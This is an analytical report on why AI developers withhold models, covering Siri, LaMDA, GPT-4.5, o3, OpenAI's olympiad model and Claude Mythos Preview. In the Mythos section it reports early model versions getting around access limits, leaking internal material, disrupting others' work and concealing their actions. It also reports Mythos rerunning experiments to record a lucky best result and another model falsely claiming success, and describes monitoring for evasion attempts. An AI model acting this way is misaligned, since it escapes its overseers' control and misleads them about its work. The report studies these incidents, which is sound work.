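At Apple's June 2025 conference, Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, said that the work on Siri "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", Fortune (2025) reported. Federighi told an interviewer that Siri had not become reliable enough in the time Apple expected, and Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, called its error rate unacceptable. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Federighi described two designs. Apple had built its demonstrations on the first, V1, and had hoped to release it by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring. After months of work to make V1 handle more actions in more apps, Apple concluded that V1 could not reach the necessary quality and moved to V2.

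People disagree about how much of V1 existed in June 2024. MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure* (2025) describes the original demonstration as effectively fictitious. It says members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of the features, and the only part running on test devices was a coloured ribbon around the edge of the screen. Federighi maintained that Apple had shown real software. Stuff reports that Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the Siri team, described a first version from 2025 in June 2026. He said it added tool calling (letting a model operate other software) to the old Siri, "and we had it working". This supports the claim that V1 existed, but not that it was ready in June 2024.

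Rockwell also gave a gentler reason for dropping V1, saying in TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) that it was not "really delivering on the vision". Walker's account of the original delay is probably more reliable, because it dates from the time of the decision, includes figures, and was meant for staff who could have contradicted it.

#### Why a good model can make an unreliable assistant

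Apple's figures describe a whole product, and a language model is only one part of it. Suppose someone asks Siri to add a friend's new address to a contact card. The system has to understand the request, find the right message, pick the right action in the right app and fill in the details correctly. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 66% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 81% of the time. These results nearly match the range Walker gave, although the number of steps and their success rates are invented.

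An assistant can therefore fail one time in three even if its language model does its own part well. Tom's Guide reports that in June 2025, while the new Siri was still unavailable, Apple let outside developers use its language models in their apps. A developer who only wants to summarize a page needs only one step to work instead of four. The delay is good evidence that the new Siri was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the models inside it were.

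#### What Apple eventually released

Apple introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It let developers test it the same day and promised users a beta, or unfinished public version, later in the year (Apple, 2026). The public got it on 14 September with iOS 27, the new iPhone software, 27 months after the first announcement. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple had used Google's Gemini models in training the assistant. Engadget's reviewers found that it could answer complex questions, but neither their finding nor Apple's announcement includes a new success rate to compare with Walker's.

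The launch also shows that a company can withhold the same product for different reasons. Apple said in June that Siri AI would initially be unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, although Mac users there would get it, and that people in China would have to wait while the company dealt with regulatory requirements. The missing iPhone version in the EU did not imply that Siri AI was unreliable, because Apple was offering it on Macs there.

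### LaMDA and the cost of a wrong answer at Google

Google announced LaMDA, a family of language models designed for conversation, in May 2021. The company did not offer it as a general product, but a small test app that opened in 2022 let people try it in a few limited ways.

Unlike Meta and Apple, Google published detailed evidence of its model's faults. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured "groundedness" by taking the model's responses that made claims about the outside world and calculating the percentage that authoritative sources could support. Three paid raters checked each response on a test set of 784 conversational turns, and the majority decided. Groundedness is not quite the same as truth, because a source can be wrong and raters may not find a source for a true claim.

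The researchers had seen that LaMDA tended to produce plausible falsehoods, and they trained it to check its own drafts:

1. The basic model writes a response.
2. The same model, trained for a second task, writes search queries about the claims in the draft and sends them to a set of tools: a search system, a calculator and a translator.
3. It reads the results and either searches again or rewrites the response to match what it found.
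4. It sends the final version to the user, with a link to the source where possible.

In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The basic model claimed that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible given the researchers' dates, which put the end of Miró's career in the late 1960s, a few years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with a supported one about Gascoigne's work in Japanese flower arrangement.

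Even with this checking, only 73.2% of LaMDA's responses containing claims about the world were grounded. If the responses were independent, the chance that five in a conversation would all be grounded was only 21%. People who could use the same kind of search tools did much better. LaMDA was much better at holding a conversation than at getting facts right, as 92.3% of its responses made sense in context. Its factual errors were a serious weakness for a company whose main product answers factual questions.

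Google's executives gave a second reason in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told a staff meeting that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would do Google more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said Google was therefore moving more cautiously than a small startup would.

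The two reasons are hard to separate. The model's mistakes put Google's reputation at risk, but they would have been less of an obstacle for a company with less to lose. A large company with a trusted product may be more likely than a startup to withhold an unreliable model, and also more likely to withhold a fairly reliable one. An outsider who knows only that Google withheld a model therefore cannot tell how unreliable it was by the standards of less cautious companies.

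In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In the promotional material, Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken such a picture with the Very Large Telescope in Chile in 2004. The market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion on the day news organisations reported the mistake. One error is little evidence of how often Bard was wrong, but this one appeared in an example that Google had chosen and had time to check. It was also the kind of plausible falsehood that Thoppilan and colleagues had described a year earlier. That March, Google began admitting users in the United States and Britain from a waiting list. By then Google had a popular competitor, so its decision to release Bard doesn't show that it had fixed the problem.

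### What an outsider could have seen at the time

These cases share several signs of poor performance, but outsiders could see some of them much earlier than others.

| Sign | Behemoth | Siri | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed date | Press leak, May 2025 | Apple's own statement, March 2025 | No public date to miss |
| Poor results | Press leaks, May and July 2025 | Press leak, March 2025 | Google's paper, January 2022 |
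| Few or no outside users | Visible from April 2025 | Visible from June 2024 | Visible from May 2021 |
| Changes to the system | Press leak, August 2025 | Apple executives, June 2025 | Google's paper, January 2022 |

Missed release dates are useful evidence because a company that always meant to keep a model private would have no reason to promise a date. Of the three companies, only Apple missed a date it had announced itself. Before the leak in May 2025, someone following Behemoth knew that Meta had reported good scores on several mathematics and science tests, that the model was still training, and that LlamaCon had passed without news of a release. The choice of tests might have aroused some suspicion, since by Milgrom's reasoning a seller who can report only a few facts picks the most flattering. But the unfinished training was also an obvious and innocent reason for Meta not to have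 released the model.

Leaks gave outsiders the most specific information, but many of the articles shared a source. Engadget, SiliconANGLE, Nusca, and Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, all relied on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so the four articles count as one piece of evidence. The *New York Times* report in July added more, though some of its sources may have been the same people. Reuters had its own source for Avocado. The Avocado leaks also show that insiders can give the wrong release date even when they are right about a model's performance, as Meta's later test results broadly suggest they were.

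Changes to a withheld system suggest that the developer saw a fault worth fixing. Apple replaced Siri's design and Google added a search step to LaMDA, whereas OpenAI did not report fixing GPT-2's output before releasing the full model. The public usually learns of such changes late. Apple explained the new design three months after announcing the delay, and news that Meta was starting again came out only after the company had given up on Behemoth.

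A lack of outside users is the easiest sign to see that a model doesn't work well enough, but it is weak evidence by itself because every fully withheld model lacks them. It is stronger evidence when a company advertises features to the public but lets nobody outside try them. Apple did this in 2024, when it demonstrated the new Siri without giving developers a version to test. In 2026, it gave developers the software on the day of the announcement and released it to the public 14 weeks later.

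## Held back for cost or advantage: GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's mathematics model

A model can work well and still cost too much to offer widely. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 when it said it was unsure whether it would keep selling GPT-4.5 to developers. Cost is probably also why it never released the version of its o3 model that set a record on a reasoning test in December 2024. OpenAI said much less about why it held back the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

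### What it costs to answer a request

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. Providers usually answer many requests together, in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time per token for the simplest case, in which the model fits on one chip, uses all its weights for every token and handles only short texts:

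chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and 2N ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time spent reading, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

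Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of two bytes each, and a chip can read 3 trillion bytes and do 900 trillion operations a second. Reading the weights takes 0.02 seconds. At the rental rate Erdil assumes, $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11 if the chip serves one request at a time and about 4 cents if it serves 300. Batches larger than 300 don't lower the cost per token any further, because the chip's arithmetic speed has become the limit.

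By the same formula, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much per token. It would also need several chips, and passing results between them takes time. In a version of the calculation with many chips, Erdil finds that the fastest possible service uses about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest. An expensive model may also attract too few requests to fill its batches, which raises the cost of each request further.

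Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but for each request the chip also stores and rereads a record of the text so far, which grows with every token. *SnowballCost* (2026) therefore splits the cost of generating text into a shared part for the weights and a separate part for each request's record. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, are expensive because they produce more tokens and the later tokens cost more than the early ones.

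A provider short of chips also has to consider which other customers it would turn away. In an invented example, a chip rents for $2 an hour and in that time can generate either 20 million tokens with a small model, sold at $1 per million, or 1 million tokens with a large model, sold at $15 per million. Both bring in far more than the rent, so a company with spare chips should sell both. Once every chip is busy, an hour spent on the large model earns $15 but loses $20 in small-model sales. The company then has a reason to withdraw a model that works and makes money. Such shortages are common. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group's list of its publications, notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Whether a shortage also explains Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview is in dispute.

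### GPT-4.5, which developers could buy for four and a half months

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". It was the company's largest model for chat, and its price was far above those of OpenAI's other models, as The Decoder reported:

| Model | Dollars per million input tokens | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 150 |
| o1 | 15 | 60 |
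| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10 |

A help desk that sends 3,000 tokens with each request and gets 500 back would pay 30 cents per request for GPT-4.5 and 1.25 cents for GPT-4o. At 10,000 requests a day, that is $3,000 a day for GPT-4.5 and $125 for GPT-4o. These figures reflect OpenAI's prices rather than its costs, and OpenAI may have set the prices high partly to keep demand down.

On the first day, only developers with paid accounts and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, could use GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan and the Team plan would get it the following week, and companies and universities the week after. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and would add tens of thousands within days. TechSpot (2025) provides some independent evidence of a shortage,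 noting that ChatGPT users had been complaining for weeks of slow responses from GPT-4o.

OpenAI said from the start that it was still deciding whether to keep GPT-4.5 in its API, as it had to "balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". The same chips can serve customers or train the next model, so OpenAI was weighing GPT-4.5 against its own research as well as other uses of the chips.

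Poor output reliability is a weak explanation for these doubts. On SimpleQA, a test of short but difficult factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 gave a false answer 37.1% of the time. That rate is high, but GPT-4o's was 61.8%, and OpenAI had no such doubts about that model.

A better rival explanation is that GPT-4.5 was poor value. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on only 57% to 63% of queries. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3% to GPT-4.5's 36.7% on a mathematics competition and 61.0% to its 38.0% on one coding test, though GPT-4.5 scored higher on another. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", and that the company deleted the line within hours without explanation. Meta's Behemoth drew a similar complaint, that it seemed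 to improve too little for its size. The two explanations are hard to separate, because whether a model is too expensive depends on how much better it is than a cheaper one.

On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, a new model priced at $2 per million input tokens, which OpenAI (2025) described as similar or better "on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". One developer disagreed, replying to OpenAI's removal notice (2025) on the company's developer forum that GPT-4.1 had beaten GPT-4o in the developer's own tests but was still "far from 4.5-preview".

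GPT-4.5 was also in production use during these months. GitHub offered it in Copilot, its programming assistant, and it was still available there in June, when GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025) told customers to prepare for its removal. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that individual ChatGPT users would keep the model. Someone who looked only at the API in late July 2025 would have seen a preview model that its developer had withdrawn after a few months, and might well have thought it had failed.

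### The o3 configuration that nobody could buy

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for earlier language models. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, tested two configurations on the same 100 semi-private tasks. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation.

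The second configuration used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per task. Because o3 had no price yet, ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models, and its estimate changed with the model it chose. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reports a first estimate of about $3,000 per task and a revised one of about $30,000. The current version of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) uses the later price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and gives $4,560 per task, or $26 for the configuration with 6 attempts. A person would do the same task for about $5. The o3 estimates are based on retail prices, so they don't show what OpenAI spent.

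In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell o3 separately but would make it part of GPT-5. The company reversed this plan and released a model called o3 on 16 April, but this was not the model it had previewed. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and allowed it less computation per question.

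The model on sale did worse on the puzzles. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and timed out or failed to respond on the rest, so ARC Prize left those results off its leaderboard. On this test, then, the unreleased configuration was much more dependable than the one on sale. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles and said it had not trained the later model on them directly.

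The preview also shows that cost and output reliability are partly interchangeable. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If a company runs it eleven times and takes the majority answer, the result is right about 92% of the time, at eleven times the cost. Whether such a model is unreliable or expensive depends on the budget, and a configuration withheld by its developer can be both too expensive to run and not reliable enough at a price anyone would pay.

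### The model that reached olympiad gold

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. According to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the model reportedly worked under the same conditions as the contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no internet or calculator. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, a level that fewer than 9% of human contestants reach.

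In the statement Willison quoted, Wei added that this was "an experimental research model" and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Altman put the wait at "many months" and said the model used new research techniques that "we will use in future models". Neither gave a reason for holding the model back beyond calling it experimental.

Several explanations are possible. "Experimental" may mean that the model was good at proofs but erratic at everything else, in which case it would be partly right to infer instability from withholding. Results on six problems cannot settle this, because they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed if it tried the same problems again, and no evidence of whether it could handle other work, such as a customer's invoices. Cost may also have mattered. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs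 Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person team that set out to make a model think on its own for hours, which uses a great many tokens. OpenAI did not publish a cost.

In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one contributor took Altman's statement to imply that GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, might be well behind the company's internal models. This is the opposite of the conclusion this report tests, that a withheld model is too unstable for production use.

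Customers can now buy models that are at least as good at mathematics. It is harder to establish whether this model's techniques also reached products. Altman promised to use them, but OpenAI does not disclose how it trains its commercial models, and a later model could have reached the same level by another route.

### Keeping a model for oneself

A company may also hold back a working model to gain an advantage over its competitors, most obviously in research. In 2026, for example, Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for its own work without planning to release it. Meta similarly used Behemoth to teach its smaller models. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply, though this need not involve unreleased models.

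Developers in these cases used unreleased models for their own work, but this does not prove that they withheld the models for that purpose, because a company can sell a model and keep using it. Internal use is a reason to withhold a model only if customers would take up chips that researchers need, or if rivals would gain as much from the model as its developer does. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.5 is direct evidence of the concern about chips, but the evidence in these cases for the concern about rivals is only circumstantial.

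Fear of distillation is a more specific version of that second concern. A rival with API access can collect a large number of the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is a cruder version of what Meta did with Behemoth. Rivals can't do this if the developer doesn't release the model.

OpenAI did not mention the risk of being copied when it explained its plans for GPT-4.5 or the olympiad model, so as a motive in either case it is conjecture. It fits OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4.5 from the API, where software can gather answers in bulk, but keep it in the chat window, where that is more awkward. It fits poorly with the timing, because developers had already had the model for six weeks when OpenAI announced its removal, and the company then gave them another three months. A rival could have bought a billion tokens of output for $150,000, a small sum for a company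 that trains large models. The high price and long notice period make much more sense if OpenAI was saving chips than if it was afraid of being copied.

Developers also choose when and in what form to launch a model. OpenAI briefly planned to include o3 in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately because, according to Data Phoenix, the company wanted to offer integrated systems. It was therefore willing to hold back a standalone model because of how it packaged its products. It would be conjecture to say that OpenAI was saving o3 or the olympiad model for a moment that would hurt a competitor. The olympiad announcement does show that a company can get publicity from a model without selling it. The organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, and OpenAI announced its result nine days early.

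However, a developer that delays releasing a finished model for six months to make a bigger impression may lose half or more of the time before open models match it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer's graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

### Why cost is a reason that expires

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. In the most striking example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question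 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

If prices fell 13-fold a year, a task that costs $4,560, like those in the larger o3 test, would take about two years and eight months to reach the $5 that a person charges. This is only an illustration, since prices on one test need not fall as they do on others. Still, it suggests that a developer's claim that an ability is too expensive to sell should become less convincing within a few years, and often much sooner.

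*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, using an index of 21,024 list prices adjusted for the models' capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. At that rate, the price of the same task would take more than 13 years to fall to $5. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a score, whereas Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale. The cheapest model is more relevant to when a developer could afford to offer an ability, but Zhu's data do not establish that the adjusted price of a completed task, rather than of a token, fell at all.

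Zhu also shows that the list prices of existing models barely moved, and that the whole decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A model that is too expensive today may therefore never become a product, even if its abilities reach the public in another model. OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1, at less than a thirtieth of the input price, rather than making GPT-4.5 cheaper. An outsider waiting for GPT-4.5 to return to the API as proof that it had worked would never have seen that proof.

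*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running the most advanced models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as developers make them larger and have them reason for longer. A company may therefore find its best new model too expensive to offer to everyone, even when the abilities of last year's best model have become cheap to provide.

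## Claude Mythos Preview: misuse, capacity or publicity

Claude Mythos Preview, like GPT-4.5, was expensive to run, but Anthropic said it withheld the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do serious damage with it. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve the model, or that it wanted the publicity. All three explanations are compatible with a model that works well, and Anthropic's staff had been using early versions for six weeks when the company announced it. Anthropic published a long account of the model's faults, so outsiders know more about its stability than about that of most withheld models.

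### From internal use to a public successor

Before Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, it restricted access to a small testing group for 24 hours while they checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not taken this precaution with earlier models.

The public learned about the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

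On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the first users as eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their terms of use limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

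Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to any customer, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic has kept Fable public and Mythos restricted since then, apart from an interruption that began in June, when the US government intervened.

### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Mythos Preview's tests and risks, attributes the decision to withhold the model from the public "largely" to its cybersecurity skills. With little human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks. Defenders and attackers both want that ability, so Anthropic gave defenders the kind of head start that Landolt and colleagues modelled.

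According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic had concluded that those risks remained low. It thought the danger from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it put the model on general sale.

If no written rule forced Anthropic to restrict the model, as the footnote indicates, unstated reasons such as cost or publicity could more easily have influenced the decision. But the footnote also counts against one version of the instability explanation, that the model failed a test company policy required it to pass.

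Anthropic researchers later explained their worry more precisely in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview could turn individual flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. Every step in such a chain has to work, so a rise in reliability at each step can turn a rare success into a routine one. To illustrate with invented figures, a model that manages each step of a five-step attack half the time would complete about 3% of its attempts, while a model that manages each step 90% of the time would complete 59%.

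Mythos Preview built 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had on general sale, had built only two in several hundred attempts. On 35 older hacking exercises, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each one, so its pass^10 on that test was 100%. Anthropic considers these exercises too easy to be informative about new models. Even so, it was withholding Mythos Preview partly because the model succeeded so often. This matches the last row of the earlier table, where withholding is evidence that a model works.

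Evidence of the model's hacking ability also comes from outside Anthropic. The model was the first to complete a simulated network intrusion run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and estimated that such work would take professionals days.

### How stable the model was

Success at hacking does not show that a model is reliable at other work. Overall, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in testing and early internal use. Its staff therefore gave the model wider permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. Early testers said that for the first time they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. They described the job and how to measure progress, then came back later.

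An outside evaluation compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on the same tasks and found that Mythos Preview falsely claimed success, or failed to check its work, significantly less often. Opus 4.6 was the less reliable model, yet anyone could buy it. This counts against inferring instability from withholding, because if Anthropic withheld models for unreliable output, it should have withdrawn Opus 4.6 first.

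Anthropic had an obvious interest in praising its new model, so its admissions deserve more weight than its compliments. It published several examples of poor work:

- A user asked for a technical tutorial and found four separate factual errors in it. The user asked the model twice to check its facts and still found errors afterwards.
- Asked whether Anthropic's own API would accept a certain sequence of messages, the model gave two confident answers that contradicted each other. A simple test, which the user had to request, showed that the second was wrong.
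- After speeding up a piece of software, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on unchanged code, in search of a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

In a survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The model's faults are real failures of output reliability, and a customer who encountered them might well call it unstable. But Anthropic says its models have long shared these faults, including the models it sells. The faults are a reason to supervise any of these models, but they don't explain why Anthropic sold one and withheld another.

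The model's mistakes were also sometimes subtler than those of its predecessors and took longer to find. Several engineers said that progress now depended less on the model than on how fast they could verify its work. When mistakes are harder to catch, a more accurate model can in principle produce worse results. Suppose an older model makes ten mistakes in a hundred tasks and reviewers catch nine, so one gets through. If a newer model makes only four but reviewers catch just two, twice as many get through. Anthropic published no figures that would show whether this happened with Mythos Preview.

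#### Rare but serious misbehaviour

The more worrying faults concern behavioural safety. Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" while its staff were using the model. In trying to finish a task, the model got around limits on its access, made internal material public or disrupted other people's work, and in a few cases it tried to conceal what it had done. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the training in response and considered the final version greatly improved, but it still took reckless shortcuts in many low-stakes situations.

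Anthropic's automatic monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs, mostly from earlier versions. At that rate, a company that generated a million outputs a month could see up to 100 attempts. Most of the attempts Anthropic detected were unsubtle, and many were ineffective. Opus 4.6 was more prone to unwanted actions than even the early versions of Mythos Preview.

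Anthropic nevertheless thought that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk of this kind than any model it had previously released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because they hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Similarly, users give a more capable model harder tasks and wider permissions and watch it less closely, so it can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to undo.

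If "unstable" refers to behavioural safety, this warning is the best evidence in the card for inferring instability from the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic attributed that decision only "largely" to hacking ability, so misbehaviour may have been a lesser reason, though it seems unlikely to have been the main one. Anthropic judged that the model's value, especially for defence, justified risks it considered manageable. It also kept using the model and gave it to organisations that maintain critical software, where a badly behaved agent could do serious harm.

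However, the company did not always judge the risk well. It admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to its staff, and that the 24-hour check missed the behaviour that later concerned it most. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long tasks, and the check was too short to include many of them. Early outside users reported no serious incidents, but there were too few of them to show much about what millions of customers would have seen.

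#### The remark about a production environment

Anthropic writes in the card that, from the point of view of reliability engineering, Mythos Preview "still cannot be left alone in a production environment" to apply what engineers call generic mitigations. The sentence is about that particular job, though it could easily be misread as an admission that the model was too unstable for production use.

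Reliability engineers keep live services running. When a service breaks, they often apply a standard remedy, such as restarting a server or undoing the latest update, before they know the exact cause. If a shop's website slows down five minutes after an update but the cause is a rush of customers, undoing the update wastes time, and restarting the servers during the rush may make things worse. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview frequently mistook correlation for causation in such situations and did not reconsider when another explanation was possible. When it wrote reports on past incidents, it usually settled on one cause and overlooked other contributing causes.

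The remark is therefore a warning against making the model the unsupervised operator of a live system. It does not rule out other production uses, such as a bank having the model review code that an engineer then approves. Even within reliability engineering, Anthropic called the model a step change at two other tasks. One was the early diagnosis of faults, where the model had found what was breaking by the time an engineer had opened two dashboards. The other was working through an unfamiliar problem with a clearly defined goal. A team in London used it to set up another model in a production environment with constraints the team did not know, and it fixed the errors one by one.

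The word "still" also implies that Anthropic's earlier models, which it had sold to the public, could not do the job alone either.

### Whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity

The leaked draft is the best evidence that cost affected the decision. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote there that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) suggest that "not yet ready" referred to the model's cost rather than a fault. In them, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

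The draft also included the cybersecurity argument and the plan to give defenders a head start, so Anthropic had both reasons before the leak and did not invent the safety reason to explain an embarrassing shortage. In the April announcement, though, it made wider release depend on better safeguards and no longer mentioned efficiency.

Others soon argued that capacity was the real obstacle. The *Financial Times* reported that a wider release was waiting until Anthropic could serve the model reliably, which would be a problem with the stability of the service, not with the model's answers. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* describes a memo that OpenAI sent to some of its investors the same week. OpenAI wrote that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity (measured by electricity use) in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had ended the year with 1.4.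 It also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that limited capacity may have influenced the decision to restrict Mythos.

The memo adds little evidence of a shortage. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it was ahead of a competitor, the figure for Anthropic was OpenAI's estimate, and OpenAI was repeating an outside analyst's suggestion about Mythos. Anthropic could also have less capacity than OpenAI and still have enough. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic had struggled at times in the preceding months to keep its services online, which is stronger evidence of a shortage.

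Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive, according to Lee's *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026). This goes further than the system card, which said "largely", and is hard to reconcile with a draft that listed efficiency as a goal to reach before any general release. Lee found in May that the accusation had grown louder, partly because of Anthropic's reliability problems and partly because outside analysts had begun to doubt that Mythos was as powerful as the company claimed.

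In June, when Anthropic was certainly worried about capacity, it charged for use of Fable 5 and did not close the model to the public. It expected very high demand and told subscribers that their plans would include the model only until 22 June. After that they would have to pay for what they used, until the company had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. Developers could buy it through the API from the first day. Anthropic could have tried the same with Mythos Preview in April, at a high enough price, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5.

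A chip shortage also doesn't explain the terms on which partners got Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity and gave them up to $100 million of free usage. A company with too few chips has to limit how much people use a model, but not what they use it for. It could sell access to the highest bidders or admit customers from a waiting list. If a typical user sent three tokens for every one received, four million tokens would cost $200 at the later price, so the allowance would cover up to about two trillion tokens. The partners might take many months to use it, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had chips to spare, but the terms would be odd if its only aim was to save capacity.

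Anthropic most plausibly faced two obstacles. It was unwilling to sell the model to everyone without better safeguards, and it might also have needed a cheaper model or more chips to do so. If either obstacle was enough by itself to keep Mythos Preview off the market, Anthropic would have withheld the model whether or not it was stable. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and an outsider learns nothing about the model's stability from the decision.

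### Whether it was publicity

The other suspicion was that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to make its model seem impressive. OpenAI's chief executive had called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and some security researchers tried to find out how special the model was.

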